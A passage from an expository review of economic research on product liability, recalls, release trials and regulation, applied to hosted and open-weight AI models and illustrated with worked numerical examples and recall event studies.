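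If a buyback is impossible, strict liability no longer weakens the incentive to design safely. In the example, the loss returns to 100 million, and the company can avoid it only by preventing the fault before launch. A developer that publishes model weights is in roughly this position, provided it can pay the damages. With a hosted model, the developer can cut off customers without their agreement. In the example, it could avoid 100 million in damages by cutting off all one million customers, who would together lose 120 million in value. It might therefore withdraw the model too readily, unless refunds and lost subscriptions cost it enough to deter it.

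Real customers respond less predictably than those in the model. Spier describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma offered a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate for a faulty gas grill, and got back all but two of the nearly 1,000 grills. BernzOMatic offered $250 for gas heaters that had sold for $35, but an estimated 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters stayed in use.

Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, asks who should pay when customers ignore a recall. If the company remains liable to those customers, it may recall too rarely or offer too little towards the cost of returning the product. If it owes them nothing, more customers return the product, but the cost of these returns may again lead the company to recall less often. A compromise is to reduce the company's liability after a recall without ending it.

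For an open-weight model, the closest thing to a recall is releasing a corrected version, which many users may not adopt. Ending the developer's liability once that version is released might be fair to users who chose to keep the old one, but it would be much harder to justify to third parties whom those users then harmed.

### When a recall brings in lawsuits

Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, uses "recall" to mean ending sales, as a drug company does when it withdraws a medicine. In this model, victims often don't know what harmed them. For example, a heart attack might come from a painkiller or from years of greasy food. When the company withdraws the painkiller, the public takes this as an admission of guilt. This leads people to sue who otherwise would not have, including some whom the drug never harmed.

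Suppose a company has sold a drug for two years when it learns there is a 50% chance that the drug causes heart attacks. If it does, those heart attacks do 50 million dollars of harm a year. Users' heart attacks from other causes do another 50 million dollars of harm a year. One more year of sales is worth 20 million dollars but would cause expected harm of 25 million, so the company should stop selling the drug.

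If the company keeps selling the drug, and courts make it pay only for the heart attacks that the drug causes, it expects to pay 75 million for three years of harm. Sales bring in 20 million, so it expects to lose 55 million. If it stops, the drug has caused only two years of harm, but everyone who had a heart attack in those years sues. They all win if the drug proves harmful, so the company expects to pay 100 million. It therefore keeps selling, which leaves it 45 million better off than stopping. Doubling the damages increases this advantage to 70 million.

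If the withdrawal attracted no extra claims, the company would expect to pay 50 million after stopping, so it would stop. It would also stop if the suspicion arose about five weeks after launch, when few past users could sue.

The company in the example also has no reason to study the risk. Even if a study proved the drug harmful, the company would be better off selling it for another year, so it would pay nothing for the study. The study would be worth 10 million dollars to society, because there is an even chance that it would clear the drug and save 20 million dollars in valuable sales.

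*Before It's Too Late* also finds that companies that would consider delaying a recall put less effort into investigating defects. In its model, the temptation to delay comes early in a product's life, whereas in Ben-Shahar's it grows with the number of past customers. Both could be true of the same company, since future profits matter most at the start and past customers later.

Ben-Shahar supports the assumption about lawsuits with examples from the drug industry. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it in 2001. Within a year of the withdrawal, Bayer faced nearly 15,000 lawsuits. This is good evidence that withdrawals attract lawsuits, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits delays withdrawals.

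Ben-Shahar's main remedy is to reduce liability after a recall. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence may already help, because it stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures as proof that a product was defective. Punitive damages for deliberately delaying a recall could work in principle, but courts would have to establish what the company knew and when. The fear of lawsuits that discourages recalls may also delay launches, because a company that expects many claims after any recall has a reason to study the product for longer before releasing it, possibly for too long.

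The assumption of uncertain causes fits AI well. Bengio and colleagues note that harm is difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that developers, the businesses that use their models and individual users all share responsibility. Ben-Shahar's result also holds even if the company retrieves nothing it has sold. It may even be stronger for open-weight models, because taking down the official files could attract just as many lawsuits while existing copies continued to cause harm. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, may be able to repair it without alerting past victims.

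Fines and bans after launch can also discourage research. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate harm before launch only by taking resources from development. If the regulator would allow a product whose risks are unknown, evidence of harm only exposes the firm to fines. If the regulator would ban it, evidence could prevent the ban, but the firm gains nothing if the fine then takes all its profit. The paper focuses on products that are hard to modify, which describes models with published weights better than hosted models. The developer of a hosted model can use what it learns to fix the fault, so it has another reason to investigate.

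### How liability can raise and then lower investment

Customers are more willing to buy a product if they expect its maker to put faults right. In *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2012) combine this with the kind of trade-off that Spier describes. Greater liability increases the firm's sales, so improving safety before launch pays off across more sales (the "output effect"). It also leads the firm to do more about faults after sale, which leaves less harm for early investment to prevent (the "substitution effect").

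As a firm pays for a larger share of the harm, its investment in safety before launch can rise at first, peak somewhere short of full liability, and then fall.

In an invented example, the value of preventing a fault rises and then falls as the firm's liability increases. With no liability, the firm has 100,000 customers and a fault would cost each of them 100 dollars, so preventing it is worth 10 million dollars. If the firm pays for half the harm, it has 160,000 customers and later remedies reduce the loss to 80 dollars each, so prevention is worth 12.8 million. With full liability, it has 180,000 customers, but remedies reduce the loss to 50 dollars each, so prevention is worth only 9 million.

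The curve takes this shape if the first increases in liability raise sales a lot, while later ones mainly lead to more remedies. If remedies don't work well, investment may keep rising up to full liability. Chen and Hua find that the firm prefers full liability, although its customers may do better with less. In their 2010 working paper, they add that full liability tends to be best for society when the potential loss to customers is high.

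If the firm can't act after sale, the substitution effect disappears and more liability should increase investment. But the output effect may also be weak for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away earns little directly from extra downloads, and its liability to strangers doesn't make the model more attractive to users.

Liability can also slow sales. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) fits a model of self-driving cars to the US car market. In the model, strict liability made the cars safer in the long run, but it reduced early investment in safety and delayed their spread. A negligence rule encouraged early investment without reducing safety later.

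Many businesses build their own products on an AI developer's model, which makes it less clear who should be liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures in this supply chain, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, but not catastrophes. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit of a safer model. Making the developer liable gives similar results, since the developer can pass the cost on in its fees.

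### AI products that could cause extreme harm

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but might also, very rarely, cause harm too great for full liability to be practical. They find that it can be right to make the firm pay more than the harm it caused in ordinary accidents.

Suppose self-driving causes expected harm of 100 dollars per car each year in ordinary accidents, and another 40 dollars from extreme events that the firm could never pay for. If the firm pays damages equal to the harm from ordinary accidents, it ignores the 40 dollars and lets the car drive itself too much. If it must pay 1.4 times the harm from each ordinary accident, its expected cost is 140 dollars, the true total. Chen and Hua find that these higher damages can benefit society even when they reduce research. A well-designed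 rule can also produce the right amount of research, as long as the research reduces the AI's risks in general.

The rule falls short when the firm can direct research at the extreme risk alone. In the example, eliminating that risk would save society 40 dollars per car, but the firm would save nothing because it would still pay 1.4 times the harm from ordinary accidents. In the version published in 2026, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in this case.

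An AI developer faces a similar choice when it divides its testing budget. Higher damages for wrong answers would encourage it to test for them, perhaps at the expense of testing whether the model helps with biological weapons. This problem arises because the developer cannot pay for the extreme harm, so it should affect both hosted and open-weight models.

Liability can also fall on the organisations that need protection from a model. In Gans (2026), *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a bank gets access before an attacker to a model that can find flaws in the bank's software. Greater liability for a breach leads the bank to repair more flaws, but it also makes the attacker hurry, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability can therefore be best when the bank's head start is short, while full liability is best when the head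 start is long enough. A longer head start also makes everyone else wait longer for the model. Publishing the weights would eliminate the head start, because the attacker could download the model on the same day as the bank.

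## Economic models of release when the harm falls on the public

Market prices give developers little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as victims of AI-assisted fraud. Economists have therefore asked whether a regulator should make developers pay for this harm, limit how many people may use a new model, or investigate only after launch.

### When the developer would release, and when society would

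*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one AI developer and N households over two periods, the short run and the long run. A household that uses the AI gets some value from it, less any harm it expects from its own use. The developer is a monopolist, so it can charge users all of this net value. Each user also causes a small harm to every household, including those that don't use the AI, as when AI-driven social media distorts an election.

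The developer may suffer from this harm too. Its exposure is 0 if the harm doesn't affect it and 1 if it suffers as much as one household. The developer releases the AI to everyone at once if

exposure × harm per household ≤ net value, or χ × h(d) ≤ v.

A planner who counts everybody's gains and losses does so only if

(number of households + exposure) × harm per household ≤ net value, or (N + χ) × h(s) ≤ v.

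Here v is the net value per user, and h is the harm that one more user is expected to cause each household. The developer's estimate, h(d), may be lower than society's, h(s).

If the net value is 10, the exposure is 1 and there are 100 households, the developer releases the AI when the expected harm per household is at most 10. The planner's limit is 10/101, or about 0.099. With a million households, the planner's limit would fall to about 0.00001, while the developer's would stay at 10. These limits apply to a developer that faces no lawsuits, fines or loss of reputation, so they probably exaggerate the gap for a real company.

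In an invented case between the two limits, there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is harmless and a 20 percent chance that each user causes a harm of 1 to every household and to the developer. The expected harm from each user is therefore 0.2 to each of them. If all 100 households use the AI, they get a value of 1,000 per period, but the total expected harm is 2,020, so the expected net loss to society is 1,020. The developer still releases the AI, because it expects to collect 1,000 and suffer a harm of only 20. It would keep selling even after learning that the AI was harmful, because it would still collect 1,000 and suffer only 100.

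The planner would start with a small trial. Suppose a trial with five households has an even chance of revealing whether the AI is harmful, and both periods count equally.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone and keep selling | −1,020 | −1,020 | −2,040 |
| Trial with five households, then release only if the trial shows no harm | −51 | 400 | 349 |
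| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 400 is the expected value of a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) of a general release worth 1,000. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something rises with the number of users, steeply at first, so some trial is always worthwhile when the expected harm is too high for general release. They see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as a trial of this kind. A developer that expects enough harm to itself will also run a trial, but with more users than the planner would allow, because it ignores most of the harm those users cause.

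The gap between the developer's limit and the planner's widens if users overlook some of the harm to themselves. Suppose the AI seems worth 15 to each user but does 5 of harm they don't notice, perhaps by weakening their memory or flattering them into bad decisions. The developer can charge 15, so its limit rises from 10 to 15. The planner's limit stays at 0.099 because the true net value is still 10.

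The model is more cautious than it may look because it assumes that any departure from the intended behaviour does harm, whatever its direction. Greater uncertainty therefore always means greater expected harm. In practice, people may know little about a new AI model and still have good reason to expect it to be harmless.

### Why damages may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. In the example, a harmful AI used by everyone costs each of the 100 households 100, so the damages would be 10,000. A developer that accepts the 20 percent estimate expects to pay 2,000. Its expected profit from an immediate release is 1,000 − 20 − 2,000 = −1,020, the same as society's expected loss. It would therefore choose the same trial as the planner and stop selling the AI if it proved harmful.

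This works only if the developer and society agree about the risk. If the developer thinks the chance of harm is 2 percent, it expects a profit of 798 after paying 200 in damages, so it releases the AI to everyone. It would do so whenever it put the chance below about 10 percent. If it is wrong, it pays the 10,000, but this only transfers the loss from the public to the developer after the harm has happened.

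Such disagreement is common in AI. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about the technology's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about them, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed these fears as overblown.

A regulator could instead charge a fee before release, based on its own estimate of the harm. This can prevent a general release, but an optimistic developer will still want too large a trial, because it is more confident that the trial will lead to a profitable launch. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, but it cannot see what developers believe, and they would all have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

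Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a limit on the number of users. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the AI to everyone or must start with a trial limited to a certain number of users. After the trial, it either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk to make these decisions. In the model, every developer wants a trial at least as large as the regulator allows, so they all run one of exactly that size.

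The result depends heavily on whose estimate is right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society. If an optimistic developer is right, the same policy delays or blocks a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that damages work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment.

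Even when there is no disagreement about the chance of harm, damages fail to delay release if the developer cannot pay them. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer's payments in each period cannot exceed its revenue in that period. In the example, this limit reduces the damages from 10,000 to 1,000. A developer that agrees with the 20 percent estimate then expects to pay 200, the same as if it owed the full damages but believed the chance of harm were 2 percent, and it releases the AI at once.

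A fee charged in advance works better under this limit on what the developer can pay, but it is still not enough. The fee takes all the revenue from a product that society expects to be harmful, so the developer has no reason to sell it widely after the trial. During the trial, however, each user adds 10.2 to society's expected harm and the developer bears only 0.2 of that, so it again wants too many users. A direct limit on users still works because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

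An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023, revised January 2024), found instead that regulatory approval alone was not enough, while compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even with limited liability. In that version everyone agrees about the risk, but the developer also chooses how novel to make its AI, and under approval alone it chooses one that is too risky. The 2026 version adds disagreement about the risk and leaves out the choice of novelty. A real regulator would have to deal with both, so the case for relying on trials and approval without liability is weaker than the newer result suggests.

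### When a release is permanent

The 2026 paper treats irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator's best policy is then simply to allow releases that meet the planner's condition and forbid all others.

Giving the second period no weight makes the release permanent, but it also means a trial can never be worth running, because a trial has its costs in the first period and its benefits in the second. The option value of waiting disappears for the same reason. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, but later years still matter, and the developer can learn something first by giving a small group access through its own servers. It can then publish the weights only if the trial goes well.

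In the example with a 20 percent chance of harm, the simple rule forbids release, so society gains 0. A hosted trial, followed by publication if the model proves harmless, is worth 349 to society, as before.

The simple rule can also be too permissive. Suppose the chance of harm is 8 percent, so the expected harm per household is 0.08, just below the planner's limit. Suppose also, for the next table, that a full release reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and that society can then stop a hosted model but not an open-weight one. If a trial reveals nothing, general release goes ahead, because it still has a positive expected value.

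| Choice | Total for society if the release can be reversed | Total if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 1,112 | 384 |
| Trial with five households, then decide | 566 | 566 |

Immediate release is better for a hosted model, because it brings the benefits sooner and the developer can still withdraw the model, but the trial is better for an open-weight model, even though the simple rule would allow immediate publication.

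A hosted trial reveals little about the harm that altered copies of a model might do once its weights are published, because trial users cannot retrain the model or remove the developer's filters. Giving the weights to a small group would reveal more, but any member could copy them. If altered copies are the main danger, a hosted trial may reveal so little that the only choice is between allowing publication and forbidding it.

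### Who should investigate the harm

A trial is useful only if somebody looks for harm in the results. Fines and bans after launch can discourage a firm from looking. Figueroa and colleagues find that this happens under every set of rules that leads the regulator to act efficiently.

Studying harm takes resources away from development. Figueroa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's team for long-term risks. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources, but the team did not receive them, and the company later disbanded it.

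In the model, the regulator can investigate only after launch. It cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profit, which makes it too cautious. Suppose a product is worth 1 to consumers, earns the firm 1 and has an expected harm of 1.5. Society expects to gain 0.5, but the regulator sees a loss of 0.5 to consumers and wants a ban. To get the efficient decision, the law must forbid bans without proof of harm. Under that rule, evidence of harm can only hurt the firm, so the firm doesn't look for any.

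If the expected harm is 2.5, the efficient decision is to ban the product unless evidence shows that its harm is low. The firm would then like to provide that evidence. The regulator also needs a reason to investigate, but it tends to investigate too little because it ignores the profit that society would lose by banning a harmless product. In the model, the regulator investigates the right amount only if it can collect the whole profit as a fine for the benefit of consumers. The firm then gains nothing from proving that its product is fairly safe.

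Rules can encourage the firm to investigate, but only by making the regulator act less efficiently. They might let the regulator ban products without proof while keeping fines low, so that the firm fears a ban and has some profit to protect. Figueroa and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile for a product worth 2 in total, half of it to consumers. With an expected harm of between 1.22 and 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 34 to 40 percent of its resources on studying harm. Under the best available rules it spends nothing, because getting it to investigate would distort the regulator's decisions too much. At an expected harm of 1.65, it spends 38 percent, compared with an ideal of 43 percent. If the expected harm is below 1, the value to consumers, no combination of these rules can make the firm investigate.

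For AI, this suggests that regulation after launch gives developers the least reason to look for harms that everyone expects to be modest. The economic model also assumes, for simplicity, that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates it. That may be reasonable for a hosted AI model that the developer can suspend, but not for weights that people are already using.

Competition reduces each firm's effort further. In another version of the model, two firms compete for the whole market, and the winner depends partly on how much each has put into development and partly on luck. Either firm's research can reveal the harm to everyone. The next table shows the results of a numerical example in which the rules do reward firms for finding evidence.

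| Importance of luck (spread of the random factor) | Resources each firm spends on studying harm | Chance that at least one firm discovers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 18.1% | 32.9% |
| 1.5 | 26.9% | 46.6% |
| 2.0 | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| One firm without a competitor | 47.5% | 47.5% |

When luck matters little in development, a small lead wins the market, so neither firm can risk diverting effort to studying harm. When luck matters more, each firm still puts less effort into studying harm than a monopolist would, but two firms looking for harm can be more likely to find it than one. Their total effort can even exceed the efficient level.

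AI developers that believe a few weeks' lead will decide the market are probably closer to the top row. The benefit of having several firms also depends on whether they share their findings, and Figueroa and colleagues assume that all findings become public. They note that firms able to hide their findings might investigate either more or less. Even published findings may not apply to a competitor's product. Evidence that one model can plan cyberattacks suggests that similar models might too, but a fault in a single update to GPT-4o may reveal little about other firms' models.

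### Liability, withdrawal orders and authorisation

The benefits of a product can also fall on the public, and this changes which policy works best. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; final version 2022) compares three policies for a firm that can test a product, launch it and keep learning about it afterwards. The firm can be liable for harm, a regulator can order it to withdraw a dangerous product, or the regulator can control both launch and withdrawal, which the paper calls authorisation. Without any of these policies, the firm in the model launches at once and never withdraws.

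Making a firm pay for all the harm of a bad product leads to the right decisions if the firm also collects all the benefit of a good one. If it collects only part of the benefit, full liability is too harsh. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society, of which the firm collects 4, while a bad one costs society a net 10 a year but still earns the firm 4. Other people then lose 14 a year from the bad product, and a firm that must compensate them in full loses 10 a year.

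If the firm ignores anything it might learn later, it will sell only when the chance that the product is good exceeds 71 percent (10/14). Selling is worthwhile for society whenever that chance exceeds 50 percent. Reducing the damages from 14 to 8 lowers the firm's threshold to 50 percent, because it then gains 4 from a good product and loses 4 from a bad one.

But the firm's gains and losses are now only 40 percent of society's, while it still pays the full cost of testing. It gives up on promising products too early and launches others after too little testing. Henry and colleagues find that both problems persist to some degree even at the best level of liability. A developer can therefore test too little both because it escapes some of the harm from a bad product and because it collects too little of the benefit from a good one.

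A withdrawal order can remove a product at the same point as liability would, but it lets the firm keep what it earned before then. This makes launching more valuable, so the firm will test longer before giving up on a product. It may also launch on weaker evidence, especially if any withdrawal is likely to be far off.

When a product needs authorisation, the regulator can insist on enough evidence before launch, but it cannot force the firm to keep testing. The firm gives up too soon if other people would gain a lot from a good product. If they would gain little, it tests for too long, because it hopes for approval and won't bear the losses if the product is bad. The best combination of policies therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to others.

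| Benefit of a good product to people other than the firm | Best combination of policies |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability is enough |
| Small | Authorisation at the standards a planner would choose, with some liability |
| Large | Authorisation at more lenient standards, with no liability |

If the law can use liability or authorisation but not both, liability is better when the benefit to others is small, and authorisation is better when that benefit is large.

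Henry and colleagues compare these results with existing rules. Most consumer products need no approval, and their makers are liable for harm. Aircraft makers face both certification and liability, but certification is fairly quick. The Boeing 737 MAX received it 394 days after its first flight. Drugs bring large benefits to public health, and lawsuits over approved drugs are fairly rare. But drug development takes an average of 12 years from the first laboratory tests to approval, which does not look lenient. Henry and colleagues point to weak supervision after approval, and suggest that research subsidies reduce the need for leniency before approval. The comparison is therefore only a loose test of the model.

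AI could bring large benefits that developers don't collect, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use. If so, Henry and colleagues' model supports authorisation without liability. Guerreiro and colleagues favour much the same policy for a different reason. They reject damages because optimistic developers underestimate them, while Henry and colleagues reject liability in this case because it discourages useful testing. But the argument for lenient approval is much weaker for open-weight models, because Henry and colleagues assume that the regulator can withdraw a product if unfavourable evidence emerges after launch.

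### What a regulator would need

All the proposals for trials and authorisation require a capable regulator. Henry and colleagues assume the regulator tries to maximise social welfare. But they warn that the necessary expertise is hard to develop in a fast-moving industry, and that companies can easily capture a specialised regulator, making it serve their interests. Lawsuits may need less expertise from the state, because the people harmed bring the evidence.

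Guerreiro and colleagues also worry that dominant firms could shape the rules. They add that harm to the public is hard to measure and that high compliance costs could discourage innovation. Their model leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial. In the earlier example, the trial was worth 349 to society, so if setting it up and reviewing the results cost 400, it would be better not to release the AI at all. The model also covers only one country, and a national regulator has little reason to count harm abroad.

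Aircraft certification shows how a shortage of expertise can affect a regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long delegated part of its certification work to the industry. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 government audit, which found that one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

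## Studies of share prices and reputation after recalls

The economic models don't show how much a company loses when its product fails. In the example of an extra month of testing, the developer ran the tests only if it expected to bear at least a third of the harm. Nobody has measured that fraction for an AI company. But for publicly traded companies, researchers can see how much shareholders lost when news of a fault came out, and whether repairs, damages and fines explain the whole loss.

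### How an event study works

An event study compares how a share price moved around a piece of news with how it would probably have moved otherwise. The difference is the abnormal return. Suppose a carmaker worth $10 billion announces a recall, and its shares fall by 3 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent. If the shares normally move in line with the market, the abnormal return is −2 percent, a loss of $200 million. If repairs will cost $50 million and investors expect $70 million in damages and fines, the remaining $80 million is the reputational penalty.

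A fall in share price after a single recall is weak evidence that the recall caused it, because share prices also move for no obvious reason. If a company's share price typically moves 2 percent a day at random, a 2 percent fall is unremarkable. Averaging over 100 separate recalls shrinks the random part to about 0.2 percent, so an average fall of 2 percent would be strong evidence that recalls lower share prices.

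Even an average across many recalls can misstate the loss they cause. Investors may have expected the recall. If they thought it 40 percent likely, the price had already fallen by 40 percent of the eventual loss, and the drop at the announcement reflects only the remaining 60 percent. The company may also have published bad sales figures on the same day.

A price reaction also may not measure an event's eventual cost. *Event Studies*, a guide to the method, reviews 2026 evidence that price reactions on the day company acquisitions were announced did not correlate with later measures of the value created. A recall is easier to understand than an acquisition, but investors still have to guess what it will cost.

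### The dispute over car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to drugs and to major recalls by American carmakers between 1967 and 1981. In both industries, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, about twelve times as much for cars. Rivals lost value too, which suggests that investors saw a recall as bad news about the whole industry. If these results are right, a carmaker has a strong reason to find faults before launch even when the law makes it pay only for repairs.

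Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper with the same main title as the earlier study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They found no significant effect on share prices after removing cases in which other news could have moved the price.

Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, identified 147 major recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They analyzed the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed during the previous year. For each company, they took the average daily return over 229 earlier trading days as normal. Over the day before the announcement and the day itself, the shares fell a total of 0.64 percent more than normal, close to the 0.81 percent that Jarrell and Peltzman had found over three days. But on the sixth and seventh trading days after the announcement,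 the shares gained 1.11 percent, more than they had lost.

Bromiley and Marcus suggest that investors overreact to dramatic news and then correct themselves. Their daily figures only partly support this, because the shares fell another 0.77 percent over the next three days. By the tenth day they were about 0.67 percent below their level before the recall, relative to normal. Chance alone could easily produce a change of that size over ten days. The study is therefore good evidence of a small initial fall, but it doesn't show whether the fall lasted.

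Share-price reactions also varied widely. The average fall was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the US government was enforcing its recall rules vigorously. Chrysler, then close to bankruptcy, had some of the largest losses. In about 40 percent of recalls the shares did better than normal, and on 64 percent of the announcement days the *Wall Street Journal* carried other stories about the same company. A manager who remembered only a few recalls could reasonably conclude that investors didn't care about them, so even a real average loss may do little to make managers test more.

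### Was it worth launching the Pinto early?

Bromiley and Marcus also calculated whether selling a car with a known type of defect could be profitable. They used the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s with a dangerous fuel tank, which Ford brought to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. In 1981 dollars, skipping the repair and launching early were together worth between $29 million and $55 million, while lawsuits cost between $24 million and $34 million. Without a recall, Ford would have made a net gain of between $5.3 million and $21 million.

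A recall of 1.5 million cars directly cost between $34 million and $151 million, including lost sales. An early launch therefore paid as long as the chance of a recall was below about 15 percent. The chance could realistically have been that low, since only seven of the US regulator's 29 requests for recalls of American vehicles between 1981 and 1987 led to a recall.

If managers instead judged the cost of a recall by the average fall in share prices, it came to 0.64 percent of Ford's $4.2 billion market value, or $27 million. Launching early was then profitable if the chance of a recall was below 20 percent, using the low estimate of the gain, or below nearly 80 percent, using the high estimate.

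The share-price calculation probably makes the early launch look too attractive, because it applies an average that includes recalls of little more than 20,000 Fords to a recall of 1.5 million. The calculation based on direct costs is more convincing, and it closely resembles an AI developer's choice between launching now and fixing a fault first. It also shows why the size of the penalty is not all that matters, since a developer that expects nobody to trace the harm to its model may ignore even a very large penalty.

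### Later recalls and the effect on rivals

The more recent *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. Like earlier work, it found that share prices fell significantly around the announcement, but the total abnormal return was no longer significant over the period that followed.

Recalls seem to hurt share prices most when the fault can injure people. AXA XL's *Recall Impact Study Brings Unexpected Results* describes research on American meat and poultry recalls, in which companies lost 1.15 percent of their value within five days of a recall in the most dangerous class. Milder recalls had no significant effect. This may help explain why studies that mix trivial and serious recalls disagree.

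*Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* (Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin, 2004) examines Bridgestone's recall of Firestone tyres linked to rollover accidents in the Ford Explorer. Bridgestone and Ford both initially lost far more market value than the recall itself would cost. The losses were roughly what investors would expect if nearly everything went wrong, including lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales. Both companies recovered their market value as the actual costs became clearer. A study of only the first few days would have reported a huge reputational penalty, when much of the loss reflected fear of costs that never arose.

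The major competitors of Ford and Bridgestone gained value, and rivals also gained briefly in the study of 1,460 recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman found the opposite. Both effects probably occur. A recall can make customers distrust a whole type of product, or it can send them to another brand.

Whether a recall helps or hurts rivals overall affects the incentives for testing. If rivals gain, part of the recalling company's loss becomes their profit and is not a loss to society, and they have less reason to help one another find faults. If rivals lose, the whole industry has a reason to agree on common tests, because one careless firm can damage the others. An AI failure could have either effect. A chatbot that invents legal cases might make lawyers distrust all chatbots, while a long outage at one developer would mostly send customers to its competitors.

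### Whether investors punish an early recall

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied recalls through the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007. Companies that acted early lost more market value than those that were more passive. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors take a quick response as a sign that the fault is serious and will be expensive.

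If managers know this, they have another reason to delay, besides the fear of lawsuits in Ben-Shahar's model. But the comparison does not show that companies that recalled early would have lost less by waiting. Companies may act quickly when they know that a fault is bad, and waiting could then have made the loss much larger.

Marcus and Goodman (1991), in *Victims and Shareholders*, found that what helps the victims of a corporate accident can hurt the company's shareholders. This conflict arises when the victims have urgent needs and the company may owe a great deal, but managers can plausibly blame circumstances outside their control. An AI developer is often in the same position, because it can blame a criminal user or a business that deployed the model badly.

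Some evidence suggests that recalls improve later products. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls afterwards. Better reliability explained part of the improvement. Some of the rest may have come from the repairs themselves, since a larger recall fixes more of the dangerous cars already on the road.

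### What a good reputation is worth

An event study measures a loss after one failure. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) uses an economic model to examine whether the threat of such losses makes companies careful enough. In the model, customers cannot see how much care a company takes, only how long it has gone without a recall, and they pay more for products from companies with longer clean records. A recall reduces the company's value to that of a new entrant, and the company must also compensate its customers in full.

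Suppose a new entrant is worth 100 and a company with a long clean record is worth 108. A recall costs 1 in compensation. The established company stands to lose 9, while a company that has just had a recall stands to lose only 1. The established company therefore takes more care. In the model, the effort a company puts into avoiding defects is equal to

value of its reputation + direct cost of a recall.

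So a company is least careful just after a failure, when it has no reputation left to protect. This fits the meat study, in which a first recall hurt the share price more than a repeat did. It is harder to reconcile with the evidence that carmakers improve after large recalls.

Jovanovic fits the model to 48,000 records of American vehicle recalls from 1978 to 2007. Recalls become less frequent as a product ages. In the model, this happens because the company's reputation grows and it takes more care. On average, reputation is worth 8.3 percent of a company's value, measured against the book value of its capital. Consumer welfare is only 26 percent of the best attainable level. Companies put in about 15 percent of the ideal effort, even though they compensate every customer and the model includes no harm to outsiders. Reputation helps, but the loss after a recall is far too small to make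 up for customers' inability to see quality in advance.

These numbers depend on an estimate that other researchers dispute. Carmakers do not have to publish what each recall costs, so Jovanovic assumes how far a company's value falls for every dollar of direct cost. One version uses Jarrell and Peltzman's multiple of twelve, but the main results use six, which is closer to the average of several studies and fits the recall data better.

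| Result in Jovanovic's model | Value falls by 6 times the direct cost | Value falls by 12 times the direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value a reputation can reach, relative to capital | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Average loss of company value at a recall | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Recalls per company each year, as estimated | 0.149 | 0.175 |
| Recalls per company each year under the best policy | 0.016 | 0.034 |
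| Best tax on each recall, relative to average company value | 60.5% | 55.0% |

Changing the multiple from six to twelve makes little difference. It matters more whether the true multiple is close to one, as it would be if Hoffer and colleagues were right that recalls have no detectable effect on share prices. Reputation would then have no value in the model, and companies would take only as much care as the direct cost justified. At Jovanovic's main estimates, welfare without reputation is about 4 percent of the best level. A smaller multiple therefore strengthens the conclusion that companies take too little care.

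The average loss of about 7 percent also looks far too high compared with the 0.64 and 0.81 percent that researchers measured for carmakers. Jovanovic answers that a real carmaker sells many models, so recalling one affects only part of its value. That is reasonable, but it means the 8.3 percent figure does not describe any actual carmaker very precisely.

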